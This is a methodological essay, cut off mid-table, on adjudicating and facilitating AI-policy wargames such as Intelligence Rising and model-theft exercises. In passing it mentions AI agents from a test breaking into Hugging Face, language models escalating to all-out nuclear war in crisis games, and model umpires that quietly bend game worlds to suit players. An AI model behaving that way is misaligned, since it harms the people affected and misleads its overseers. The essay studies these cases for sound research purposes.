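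The US Naval War College's handbook, which Epstein quotes, still separates *rigid* adjudication, by set rules and data, from *free* adjudication, by professional judgement. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator may overrule.

Rigid rules suit artillery better than they suit AI. Reisswitz could base his tables on firing trials, but there are no comparable trials of how often a state succeeds in stealing an AI company's best model. Anyone who writes a table for that is guessing, and players may mistake the guess for data.

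Organisers can give players and the adjudicator different amounts of freedom, and *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate choices. In free Kriegsspiel, officers could only move troops on a map, but the umpire could rule as he saw fit. In the board game *Diplomacy*, players can promise one another anything, and fixed rules then decide who takes which province. The organisers of an AI game could let teams negotiate any treaty they want but use a published table to settle every attempted theft.

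### The carriers at Midway

Overruling the dice can do harm even when it is sensible. In early May 1942, officers of Japan's Combined Fleet met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse their coming attack on Midway Atoll. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, presided. According to the best-known account, a postwar history of the battle by the naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers during the game while the carriers' own aircraft were away striking the island. Okumiya, as umpire, rolled the dice and ruled nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* was later put back in play for the next scheduled operation.

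A month later American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers, and teachers of wargaming have used the story as a warning against umpires who protect the plan. But Ugaki's ruling can fairly be defended. High-level bombers rarely hit moving ships, and in the real battle the aircraft from Midway hit no carriers, while dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Three hits, or none, may well have been a better estimate than nine. Fuchida is also a doubtful witness, because later historians found serious errors in his account of the battle itself.

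In the game, the carriers were attacked while their aircraft were elsewhere. That mattered more than the number of hits, and it deserved study whatever kind of aircraft was attacking. By Fuchida and Okumiya's account, Ugaki asked the carrier staff what they would do if American carriers appeared on their flank, got a vague answer, and told them to give it more thought. But once the sunken ships were back in play, nothing in the game forced them to. An umpire who doubts a result can restore the ships, as Kernan did in 2002, but should write down the original ruling, the reason for changing it, and the question that still needs an answer.

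### Arguments and estimates

In free umpiring, the umpire's reasons for a ruling go unstated. In the late 1980s the American designer Chris Engle devised the matrix game, in which the reasons are discussed openly. A player says what the team does, what it wants to happen and why that should work. Other players say why it might fail. The adjudicator weighs these arguments and sets the dice roll needed for the action to succeed.

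This draws out and records knowledge that the players have and the organisers lack. It also rewards people who argue well. A player who knows computer security can give three plausible reasons that nobody else at the table can assess, and the adjudicator still decides which ones count.

In consensus adjudication, the group discusses the likely result until all its members agree with it or can live with it. Players tend to accept an outcome they helped to choose, but the group may defer to its most senior member, or the blue team may talk its way to success. To counter this, Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer whose advice Epstein summarises, suggests that each participant write down a probability and that all of them show their figures at once. In groups of fewer than about 20, the median sets the odds, which limits the effect of one extreme view. The organisers also keep the spread of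 the figures, because a wide spread shows what experts do not know.

### One theft under several rules

The Chinese team orders the theft. Under the organisers' fixed rule, stealing weights from a well-defended company requires a total of 8 or more on two dice. Fifteen of the 36 possible rolls reach that total, so the theft has a 42% chance of success.

The organisers could also run the same move as a matrix game with a starting target of 7. Each good reason the move would succeed lowers the target by one, and each good reason it would fail raises it by one. The Chinese team points to an employee it has recruited inside the company, a rushed product launch, and its earlier break-ins at similar firms. Blue replies that the weights sit on isolated machines and that the company watches for large transfers. With three reasons for and two against, the target falls to 6. Two dice total 6 or more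 in 26 of 36 possible rolls, so the move has a 72% chance of success.

The gap grows if the organisers decide that a theft takes several steps, such as getting into the network, getting the file out, and getting the model to run in China. If all three must succeed at the same odds, the theft has a 7% chance of working under the fixed rule and a 38% chance under the matrix rule. Over a series of 20 games, it would work once or twice under the fixed rule and seven or eight times under the matrix rule. Organisers could then write in one after-action report that thieves usually steal nothing useful, and in another that theft is a serious threat, although the players had made the same decisions in both series.

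An expert's estimates affect the result in the same way. If an engineer gives each of the three steps a 50% chance of success, that implies about a 13% chance that the whole theft succeeds. A colleague's estimate of 70% per step implies 34%. If the most sceptical person in the room says 20% and the least sceptical says 90%, their estimates imply chances of under 1% and about 73%.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. A single well-placed employee or alert guard could make all three steps easy or ruin them all, respectively. With one roll for the whole operation, the fixed rule would give a 42% chance instead of 7%. The number of rolls can therefore affect the result more than the target does, but players are much less likely to question the number of rolls.

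### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising, the AI game with the longest published record, combines dice and fixed scores with a lot of free judgement. In the basic version, two teams play governments (the United States and China) and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session takes about four hours and usually covers ten to 14 years in two-year turns, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin developed it.

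In the game Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, the teams negotiate each turn and then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and tells the players what the world now looks like. Each team gets two policy actions, which it can word however it likes, and also divides its AI research capacity among projects. A team can keep either kind of move secret, and the facilitator then rules on it privately. With only two actions for two years, a government that uses one on an election and one on Taiwan has none left for AI safety.

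Each team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. The tree has two lanes, one for systems that use language and model the world, and one for systems that learn by trial and error in ever more complex settings. New products create "concerns", such as mass unemployment, that lower a shared score for global stability unless somebody deals with them. The stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and has often fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

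Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree, and the designers compare its effects to those of farming or the steam engine. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy it, each one rolls, and a single unsafe system makes the ending bad for everyone. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the game would end well 70% of the time with one deployment, 49% with two and 34% with three. Each team has its own victory conditions, and there are also conditions under which everyone loses.

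Much of this still depends on the facilitator. When an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. When two blocs sign a treaty to slow down, the facilitator privately asks each party whether it complies, and makes cheating harder if the players put work into verification.

### Forty-three games

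Gruetzemacher and colleagues examined 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Three of the four authors ran the games. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, and usually had eight to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked, or was training to work, in AI or AI governance. Eight games were online. Of the 35 held in person, 21 were in the United Kingdom, one was in Singapore, and the rest were elsewhere in Europe or in the United States.

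The three facilitators had filled in a report form for 17 of the games. Using those forms as a reminder, each listed lessons separately. They then sorted the lists together into 12 recurring storylines, in a session led by the fourth author. The study therefore reports what three people remember as typical, and seldom reports how often something happened. The facilitators had also compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

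Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game rules beside most of the storylines, which makes it possible to ask where each came from.

| Storyline | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Spying and theft of AI secrets are widespread | A cyber power score, secret moves, and dice to settle each attack | To spend scarce actions on theft |
| Companies outrun governments | A design in which companies race ahead unless governments act early | To deal with current problems instead of coming ones |
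| Several teams reach transformative AI on the last turn | The technology tree, and sometimes a breakthrough that the facilitator announces | To race for it |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | Victory conditions and scores for military and cyber power | To attack |
| Teams split into national blocs | Two countries, each with its own companies | To plan together; Chinese teams did so without instruction |
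| China nationalises its companies more easily | Extra obstacles for the American team | To attempt nationalisation late in the game |
| Treaties to slow AI break down | A secret invitation to comply or cheat | To cheat |
| American elections disrupt long-term policy | An election every second turn, settled by dice | How to portray the new president |

The remaining storylines are about companies that urge governments to take safety seriously but neglect it themselves, competition for researchers and computing power, disputes over autonomous weapons, and conflict around Taiwan. The Taiwan conflict slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

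Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed, ran and interpreted the game, and that they pushed its story in particular directions, both knowingly and unknowingly. Two of the choices they describe bear directly on their conclusions. They made AI advance faster than they thought most likely, so that players would leave expecting surprises. They also designed the game so that governments that fail to act early spend their time catching up. One of the study's five main messages for policymakers is that governments will constantly be catching up unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in foresight. That may be true, but the games are not evidence for it, because the designers built that outcome into them.

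Their recommendation that rivals coordinate has a similar problem. They report that good endings almost always followed cooperation and that military conflict never improved an ending. The players decided whether to cooperate or fight, but the facilitators decided the results, using a safety roll that gets worse with every extra team that deploys. A facilitator who believed that competition produces better safety research could have run the same 43 games and reached the opposite conclusion.

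One result depended much more on the players. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of those players knew the arguments for caution well, and some had made them earlier in the same game while playing an AI company. In some games teams agreed to pause development earlier, before anyone was close to deploying, so they seem to refuse only at the last step. The rules probably contributed, because a team that waits on the final turn gives up its victory and never sees the benefit of waiting. Organisers could test this by hiding which turn is the last and by dropping the victory conditions in half of their games. If teams still never waited, the finding would deserve attention well beyond the game.

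The role-play also limits what the games can show about states. Players came mostly from Europe and the United States and felt more at ease as Western actors than as Chinese ones. Even American players had trouble switching to a president of the other party after an election. The facilitators report that China usually behaved more steadily than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, and that they have grown more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race. The games probably don't support that change of mind, because the China players were largely Westerners interested in AI risk and had fewer obstacles to controlling their companies than the US players did.

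The choice of teams also depends on past rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues justify using few teams partly by recalling that in early free-form games, countries and groups without advanced AI research had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome, but a facilitator had decided which of their moves were useful.

### The beliefs an AI adjudicator supplies

An umpire in a naval game can look up a ship's speed in a reference book. In a game about advanced AI, nearly every ruling is affected by at least three beliefs on which informed people disagree widely. The adjudicator needs a view on the speed of progress, the ease of theft, and alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The AI Futures Project also relies on a belief of this kind when it uses dice to decide the AI's goals.

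| Belief | How it changes the game | What to write down before play |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | If transformative AI arrives in turn three, a government with two actions a turn can take six actions first; if it arrives in turn six, it can take 12 | The earliest and latest turn in which each advance can happen |
| Difficulty of alignment | If a pause raises the chance of a safe system from 90% to 95%, racing looks reasonable; if it raises the chance from 20% to 60%, racing looks reckless | The chance that a hurried system is safe, and how much each extra turn of safety work adds |
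| Ease of theft | If rivals can steal a leading model at will, no lead lasts and security matters more than research | The chance that a well-prepared attempt succeeds, and what defence costs |

Writing these numbers down lets a reader who thinks alignment is much easier or harder see which conclusions to discount, though the numbers may still be wrong. The organisers can also collect each player's estimates before the game. If a player who expects slow progress then calls a ruling absurd, the notetaker can tell whether the player objects to the ruling itself or to the numbers behind it.

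During play, the adjudicator should record a reason for every ruling, even if only in one line. Epstein cites an argument by Stephen Downes-Martin, who led a working group on the validity of wargames, that adjudicators are a game's dominant players and that analysts should study their behaviour as they study everyone else's. In a small AI game, a second person could log the facilitator's decisions, noting especially which moves the facilitator discouraged before anyone rolled a die.

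Afterwards, the organisers can recheck the logged moves using different settings and the same dice rolls. If the theft in turn two succeeds with a 72% chance of success but fails with a 42% chance, everything after it depends on that setting, and the organisers should say so in the report. This check shows how early the game would have diverged, but not how it would have continued, because the players would have faced a different situation and made different moves.

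### When a simulation sets the pace

Organisers who distrust an umpire's judgement may hope that a computer model will do better. The US Naval War College tried this in Global 21, a game for the Pacific Fleet that had more than 700 participants and ran 20 hours a day for nine days. Three of the college's staff, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, report that a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped adjudicators work out whether each side could find and track some of the other's ships, which depends on known physics.

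Using the simulation changed how the game was run. In the college's usual format, players write orders, experts rule on the results during a pause, often overnight, and then the next move begins. A detailed simulation takes longer to run and needs human decisions while it runs. It also needs exact positions, courses, speeds and salvo sizes, whereas the game concerned the choices of senior commanders. The organisers appointed players on each side as Battle Watch officers, who made the tactical decisions during the simulation, within their commanders' orders. Analysts then had to track which decisions came from the commanders and which from the Battle Watch. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to fit the turns and the players' choices to what the model can process.

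The same could happen in an AI policy game with a detailed model of cyberattacks. If the Chinese leadership decided to steal the weights, somebody would have to invent the target network, method and hour that the program would need. The output would look more precise than a roll of two dice, but the chance of success would still depend on a programmer's estimate. A simulation is worth using where good measurements exist, as with radar and ship speeds. That might be true of the supply of advanced chips, but it isn't true of the difficulty of alignment.

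### Language models as umpires

Language models don't need exact inputs, because they can read any order a player writes and produce a result in seconds. Snow Globe, a free program from the American laboratory IQT Labs, uses a language model for every part of a game. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes its very simple method of adjudication, in which the program gives the model the history of the game and the players' plans, and asks it to combine them into a coherent story of what happens over the next month or year. Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" makes the model invent events that nobody ordered, much as the "Nature" committee did at RAND in the 1950s.

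In a test, AI models played the leaders of two invented countries in dispute over a province, and a model also adjudicated. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, told to avoid war at all costs. It broke out in four runs when one leader was a hawk, whose instructions allowed starting a war, and in 14 when both were. Hogan and Brennen caution against relying heavily on the exact rates. The test mainly shows that the models follow their instructions. It can't show whether the adjudicator made war more or less likely than it should have been, because nobody ruled on the same plans by another method.

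Hogan and Brennen report that the model's rulings often repeat themselves from one move to the next or make up plans that the players never had. Invented plans are the worse fault in a policy game, because a reader of the record may mistake them for the players' decisions. Snow Globe's developers argue that a model which never made anything up could not adjudicate, and they are right that an umpire has to invent consequences. The organisers can still forbid the model to invent orders, and can check each ruling against the orders the players submitted.

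*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later game in which six people worked with AI assistants on a geopolitical crisis. The players liked it, and all who answered the survey said their assistant seemed accurate, but the survey did not test the accuracy of the adjudication. During the preparations, one small model leaned towards diplomacy whatever character it had to play. An adjudicator with the same leaning could make every crisis look manageable. *PAYADOR* (2025), a paper on role-playing games, notes that language models tend to satisfy the player's expectations, even if they have to change the game's world without good reason, and do not detect that they are doing so. If that carries over to policy games, a confident blue team would find that its plans work.

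The US Army War College tried a more cautious arrangement in a classroom game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Instructors decided who won large battles, and a model estimated losses and wrote the intelligence reports. For other moves, the instructors gave the model both sides' plans and the course material and asked it to recommend an outcome, without telling it what criteria to use. According to War Room, the model judged the plans on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and handled allies, which broadly matched the curriculum. That may be acceptable in a class, but in a game meant to test a doctrine, a model that has been given the doctrine is likely to reward players for following it.

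Epstein has measured how consistent such rulings are. He took 378 moves from nine scripted games about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Language models ruled again on how hard each move was, while its original roll of a 20-sided die stayed the same. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The move succeeded under the game's fixed rules, but failed when a model set the difficulty itself, at 12.

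When the rules set a move's difficulty and a model could only adjust it, running the model a second time changed the outcome of 3 to 6% of the moves. When the model set the difficulty alone, a second run changed 14 to 16%, nearly as many as switching to another company's model. Most of these changes did not show up in the total number of successes. A panel of four models changed 40 outcomes compared with the fixed rules, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because the changes went in both directions.

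Such changes matter more when a conclusion rests on fewer rulings. One of the exercise's findings, that a new generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein ran a model again. Another rested on 190 rulings, and in one of the repeats it lost the support of only one of its nine games. Intelligence Rising's endings often depend on a single roll, so by this standard they are among the least reliable parts of its record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report having a facilitator rule twice on the same move, and human umpires may be no more consistent than the models.

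The models' answers gave little indication that their rulings were unreliable. Each member of the panel could answer that it was not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel also did not identify the moves whose outcomes were most likely to change. Epstein was testing his own organisation's software, and his paper has not yet been peer reviewed. He measured how much rulings vary but had no way to tell which were right.

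There is still little evidence on fully open games. The review by Matlin and colleagues covers 100 works on AI in wargames from 2020 to 2025. Research has moved quickly towards games with free-form moves, but much of the work with language models uses games like *Diplomacy*, where fixed rules decide the results and scoring is easy. Few teams have tried to automate games in which both the players and the adjudicator are free. Most AI policy games are of this type.

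For the stolen-model game, an organiser could use an AI model as a second opinion. The human panel writes its ruling first, then the model rules on the same orders several times without seeing the panel's answer. If the model's rulings vary widely, or all differ from the panel's, the panel spends another five minutes on that move and records why it kept or changed its decision. Even if the model is wrong every time, this check could make the two panellists explain their reasoning, such as why they think the allies would believe Beijing.

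## Facilitating play and the debrief

The facilitator in the stolen-model game can push the blue team towards an answer, even without deciding whether the theft works or how Beijing responds. For instance, the facilitator might ask "Are you ready to halt training?" instead of the neutral "What do you want to do?" Nobody logs such a question as a ruling, so readers of the after-action report will probably think a halt was the players' own idea. *Wargame Pathologies*, a paper on how professional games fail by the US Navy research organisation CNA, counts controllers among a game's participants, along with players and observers.

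### The facilitator's tasks

The table gives neutral and leading wording for each task, in the order the tasks come up. A well-meaning person might say any of the leading versions to keep a meeting moving.

| Task | Neutral wording | Leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Brief a role | "You run the Commerce Department and can restrict exports. How you weigh the company's interests is up to you." | "You run the Commerce Department, so you'll want to protect the company." |
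| Establish what players may dispute | "Someone copied the weights nine days ago. Who did it, and what they can do with the model, are open questions." | "Let's not get stuck on whether the theft matters." |
| Control time and information | "Your agencies don't know whether other companies were hit. You have 20 minutes." | "We don't know whether other companies were hit, but I wouldn't want to be the one who waited." |
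| Draw out a quiet player | "What does this look like from your department?" | "Are you comfortable with the halt?" |
| Answer someone who rejects the scenario | "What would have to change for you to believe it? We'll note that. For now, please decide as if it were true." | "The experts who wrote this think it's quite likely." |
| Lead the debrief | "Which decision was hardest, and why?" | "What does this tell us about the need for faster attribution?" |

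A role briefing should cover what the office can order, whom it answers to and what it knows when the crisis begins. If the briefing also supplies an opinion, the player will repeat it during play. Organisers sometimes need to assign an opinion, because somebody has to defend the company. They should then print it on the role card and leave it out of the findings.

The facilitator can establish what players may dispute by reading out one list of facts that everyone must accept and another of questions that remain open. Some questions will be on neither list. Suppose the company's head of security asks whether engineers can disable the stolen copy remotely. A facilitator who improvises a "no" has adjudicated the question without a panel, dice or a log entry. It is better to pass the question to the white cell, or to say that nobody in the room knows and the team has to decide anyway.

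A facilitator's casual answer to a question can change what a group recommends. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency worried about further attacks. Players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. If a facilitator sounds grave about further attacks with one group and relaxed with the next, the groups may recommend different things for that reason alone. Organisers should therefore write answers to the most likely questions beforehand and use them with every group. They should also fix the time for each discussion. Facilitators naturally want to give extra time to a group that is close to agreement and cut off one that is going in circles, but doing so makes players look more united than they were.

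A quiet player may have nothing to add or may be deferring to someone senior. In either case, an open question about the player's own department gives them something to answer. Asking whether the player is comfortable with the plan invites a yes, and the notetaker then records agreement that the facilitator prompted.

Players who reject an AI scenario may be right, since its designers had to guess what future systems could do. The facilitator can ask what would have to change for them to find it believable, which takes perhaps a minute per objection and gives the organisers a list of the scenario's weak points. Citing the experts who wrote it may end the argument, but it also discourages players from raising later doubts. If half the group rejects the same premise, the notetaker should record which players are continuing despite their objections, because decisions based on a premise that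 people find absurd are poor evidence of what they would really do.

The US Army changed how it led debriefs in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, senior leaders had previously lectured units on their mistakes, usually in a negative tone. Under the new method, the leader asked open questions and soldiers worked out for themselves what had happened and why. In a policy game, the first questions should be about decisions the players made. If the facilitator starts by asking about attribution, that topic will probably end up near the top of the list of lessons.

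### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

Some pressure on facilitators comes from people they cannot easily refuse. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes how a game director's superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor all distort games. Downes-Martin argues that few of them are experts in game design, and that those who once were have usually lost the skill while managing other people. Successful leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events that involve chance, and many have a stake in the game's findings. He writes about directors, but in a small AI game the director is often also the facilitator.

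Downes-Martin watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative force design changes in the middle of a major game, over the director's objections. The game lost information that the sponsor needed, and analysts could not connect what happened before the changes with what came after. When a senior person demands a change, the facilitator can briefly explain how it would damage the results and add that the report will record who asked for the change and what effect it had. If the person still insists, the facilitator has to comply. The promise of a written record may work better than the explanation, since few senior people want to be named in a report as the reason for a gap in the results.

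*Senior players.* A retired three-star officer redesigned another game during play and badly damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it. Downes-Martin recommends recruiting senior players while the design is still open, taking their good ideas then, and replacing anyone who will not agree to play the game as designed. If a player tries to change it anyway, the director acknowledges the merit of the idea, explains that it conflicts with the sponsor's objectives, and asks to resume. If that fails, the director stops the game and calls the sponsor. If the former deputy secretary in the stolen-model game insisted on spending the afternoon on the president's legal powers, the facilitator could reply, "That's in the notes as something we missed. The sponsor needs to know what you'd do about the model, so please carry on with the powers on your card."

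Some sponsors want a game to support an answer they already have. Downes-Martin asks sponsors four questions in a fixed order, with the staff member responsible for the game present: what they want, why they want it, why they don't have it already, and when they will leave their job. The interview takes about an hour, and he then writes one to three pages for the sponsor to correct or sign. He once refused to continue until he had met the sponsor in person, and the sponsor then contradicted his own staff about the game's main objective. Suppose the sponsor of an AI game, when asked why they want it, says that Congress needs to see the case for an attribution centre. The facilitator then knows to be careful about that conclusion, and can point to the signed page if the sponsor interrupts the debrief to ask whether players would have liked such a centre.

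Downes-Martin's evidence about games is mostly his own experience, told from the director's side, and his remedies protect a game from everyone except its director. A facilitator who designed the scenario and has published views on AI risk may also believe they already know the answer, so a second organiser should be free to interrupt and to log leading questions. His insistence on playing the game as designed also needs adjusting for AI. A player who attacks the design of a naval game is mostly a nuisance, but when the game is about technology that does not yet exist, the objection may be the most useful thing anyone says that day, and organisers should include it in the findings even if play continues unchanged.

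Military handbooks give broader and more modest guidance than Downes-Martin, who gives directors questions to ask in a set order and a procedure for each kind of interference. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) is mainly an introduction to the topic, for sponsors as well as staff who work on games. The Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook* warns readers not to treat it as a rigid step-by-step process. NATO's handbook calls experience the best reference and advises beginners to watch and join existing games. That advice works well for armed forces, which run many games with many directors. There are far fewer AI games to watch, and a newcomer who learns by watching one designer's team may pick up its beliefs about AI along with its technique.

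### When the facilitator is also the national security adviser

In RAND's AGI exercises, the facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the committee. This makes the meeting more realistic, because the real adviser chairs such meetings, and it helps players stay in role. To hurry the discussion, the facilitator can say that the president wants options by six o'clock instead of announcing that the session is running late. Senior officials may also accept interruptions more readily from a colleague in the story than from someone outside it.

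The role also gives the organisers several ways to steer the discussion. They wrote the courses of action that the players' imaginary staffs present, and their colleague in the chair decides which one the committee discusses first, how long it gets, and when the group has agreed. The chair may then summarise the recommendation for the president, which is close to being the exercise's main result. In a real committee, a cabinet secretary who disliked that summary could telephone the president. When the adviser says that the president would never accept shutting down data centres, players also cannot tell whether a character is giving an opinion or the white cell is ruling the option out.

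A forceful chair may be realistic, since real advisers also steer discussions. But the recommendation then depends partly on that chair, and if the same RAND analyst chairs every run, the results will be more alike than they should be.

Another arrangement, which the British defence laboratory Dstl (2019) recommends in slides on games for senior officers, is to brief one of the players beforehand to act as chairperson. In the stolen-model game, the former deputy secretary already plays the national security adviser and could run the meeting, while the facilitator handles the clock, the injects and questions about the rules. Any steering would then come from a player and be part of what the organisers are studying. But a senior player who controls the agenda is well placed to redesign the game, as Downes-Martin warns.

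Organisers who chair the discussion themselves can limit their influence on it. They should offer no options, say "speaking as the organiser" before giving any ruling, and have another player draft the recommendation. They can also change the order of the options between runs. If groups keep favouring whichever option they heard first, the order is influencing them.

### What the research on debriefs shows

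Researchers have tested debriefs more thoroughly than any other part of the facilitator's work, mostly in training. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, totalling 2,136 participants or teams. On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67), or 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large effects.

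Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call the first figure a 25% improvement in performance, and *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths*, a study of clinical debriefing, repeats their range of 20 to 25%. The percentages in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's tables match a change in rank, so a 25% improvement would move a typical team from the middle of the undebriefed group to ahead of about 75% of it. It would not necessarily raise a team's output from 40 tasks an hour to 50.

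Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) found a larger average effect than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's, *d* = 0.79 across 61 studies. The two averages are not directly comparable because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur included other results of training. These include satisfaction and confidence, according to *After-Action Reviews* (2021), QIC-WD's summary for child welfare agencies.

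The case for using a facilitator is weaker than the average effects suggest. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found *d* = 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but the 0.25 comes from only two small samples, and the 0.75 falls to 0.53 when unusual studies are excluded. Keiser and Arthur found that team debriefs worked best when the teams led them. In a randomised pilot from 2026, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, teamwork improved in both groups and performance did not differ significantly between them, although participants rated the facilitated debrief as more effective. The pilot is too small to rule out a real difference, but it gives a reason not to judge a debrief by participants' ratings. Kumar and Somerville (2024), in *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education*,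 set out to review the research because it was still unclear how and why self-led debriefs affect results.

These findings apply fairly directly to a company drill in which staff practise shutting down a misbehaving AI system. The staff form a real team, they can repeat the task, and their improvement can be timed. A policy game is quite different from the settings studied. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 28 were medical. The teams had about five members on average, and the typical study included about three debriefs of 18 minutes each. A dozen officials who meet once to discuss stolen model weights have no second attempt to score and no agreed standard for scoring one. Their debrief is mainly useful for recording why they made their decisions, but neither meta-analysis measured whether debriefs make such explanations more accurate.

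Two smaller results may carry over better to policy games. Keiser and Arthur found that objective records, such as video, make debriefs more effective, and policy players probably misremember their own decisions as much as anyone else. *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings* found that a written guide changed which topics medical teams discussed but had no detectable effect on their later teamwork. That is mildly disappointing for training, but the change in topics matters in a policy game because the findings come from what players discuss. The person who writes the debrief questions therefore partly determines what the report says.

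### A two-hour session

This plan covers a short version of the stolen-model crisis, with one committee of 10 to 12 players and a scripted second turn, as in RAND's Day After exercises.

| Minutes | Activity | Facilitator's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Roles and ground rules | Reads out the fixed facts and the open questions |
| 8–18 | First briefing: the theft | Takes factual questions and uses the prepared answers |
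| 18–22 | Each player privately writes a recommendation, a main reason, and the chance that China has the weights | Collects the cards without comment |
| 22–45 | First discussion | Starts with the most junior player; gives one warning at minute 40 |
| 45–50 | A player drafts the group's recommendation, and everyone privately writes whether they agree | Does not edit the draft |
| 50–57 | Second briefing: a Chinese laboratory is running the model | Gives every group the same news |
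| 57–61 | Private written recommendations | Collects the cards |
| 61–82 | Second discussion | Starts with a different player |
| 82–87 | Second group recommendation and private votes | Ends the role-play |
| 87–90 | Pause | Hands out the notetaker's list of decisions |
| 90–95 | Each player writes which decision they would change and what information would have changed it | Stays silent |
| 95–105 | Players discuss the list by themselves | Leaves the table; the notetaker stays |
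| 105–117 | Facilitated debrief | Asks about changes between first and final answers, then about objections to the scenario |
| 117–120 | Each player writes down one moment when the organisers seemed to be steering | Collects the cards |

The plan gives the debrief 30 minutes, longer than the average in the training studies, because much of a policy game's evidence comes from the debrief. The players hold the first part without the facilitator, because Keiser and Arthur's results favour self-led team debriefs and because this keeps the facilitator from steering the discussion.

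Players write privately before each discussion partly to guard against deference. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite earlier work suggesting that structure helps team members exchange important information, but this only loosely supports the practice. A better reason is that without these first cards, nobody can tell whether the group persuaded its members or merely outnumbered them. If nine of 12 players privately favour a halt and the committee then recommends one, the discussion may have changed very little. If only three favoured it, something in the 23-minute discussion shifted the group, and the notetaker's record should show who said what.

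Briefings often overrun, and the time for players to write down their first opinions is the easiest thing to drop because it feels like an interruption. The facilitator should shorten the second discussion instead. Five fewer minutes of talk will lose a few arguments, but nobody can reconstruct a player's first opinion after the group has spoken.

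## Turning play into findings

After the stolen-model game, the organisers have the players' written orders, their private cards, a log of rulings and several hours of recorded argument. Some weeks later they may publish "Officials will halt AI training after a theft". To reach that conclusion, someone had to decide what counted as a halt, which sessions to compare and how firmly to word the result. Any of those decisions can produce a finding that did not come from what the players did.

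### From notes to counts

Analysts usually start by coding the record, which means sorting what players said and did into categories they can count. If one committee orders the company to stop training, another asks for a 48-hour pause, and a third tells the company to get ready to stop, an analyst could count one halt, two or three, depending on the definition. The organisers should define what counts as a halt before anyone reads the notes, because an analyst who already knows the results can easily pick the definition that makes the results look neatest.

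In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a study based on the online game SIGNAL, Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum had to decide which actions and games to count. They count nuclear use whenever a player plays a nuclear card, even one that only disables infrastructure, but not when a player only prepares the card. They exclude abandoned games, which is reasonable, but if people tended to quit after a nuclear attack, the remaining games would understate how often attacks happened.

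Two people should code the same notes separately, but their raw rate of agreement can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If both label 80% of passages "attribution" and the rest "other", they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these coders agree on 85% of passages, their kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is only moderate.

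Analysts also need to record a player's order separately from its result. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. A program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose an action short of all-out nuclear war and the program changed it to all-out war. Payne explains this in the text, but several footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Anyone who used those footnotes to count the model's choices would wrongly include random escalations.

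Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that debriefs can produce hundreds of pages of notes. They suggest using language models to search the notes for recurring patterns and for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions, while leaving the interpretation to people. A person should also code a random sample of the notes without seeing the model's labels.

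### Three claims and what they need

From the same set of notes, an organiser could draw any of the claims in this table, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
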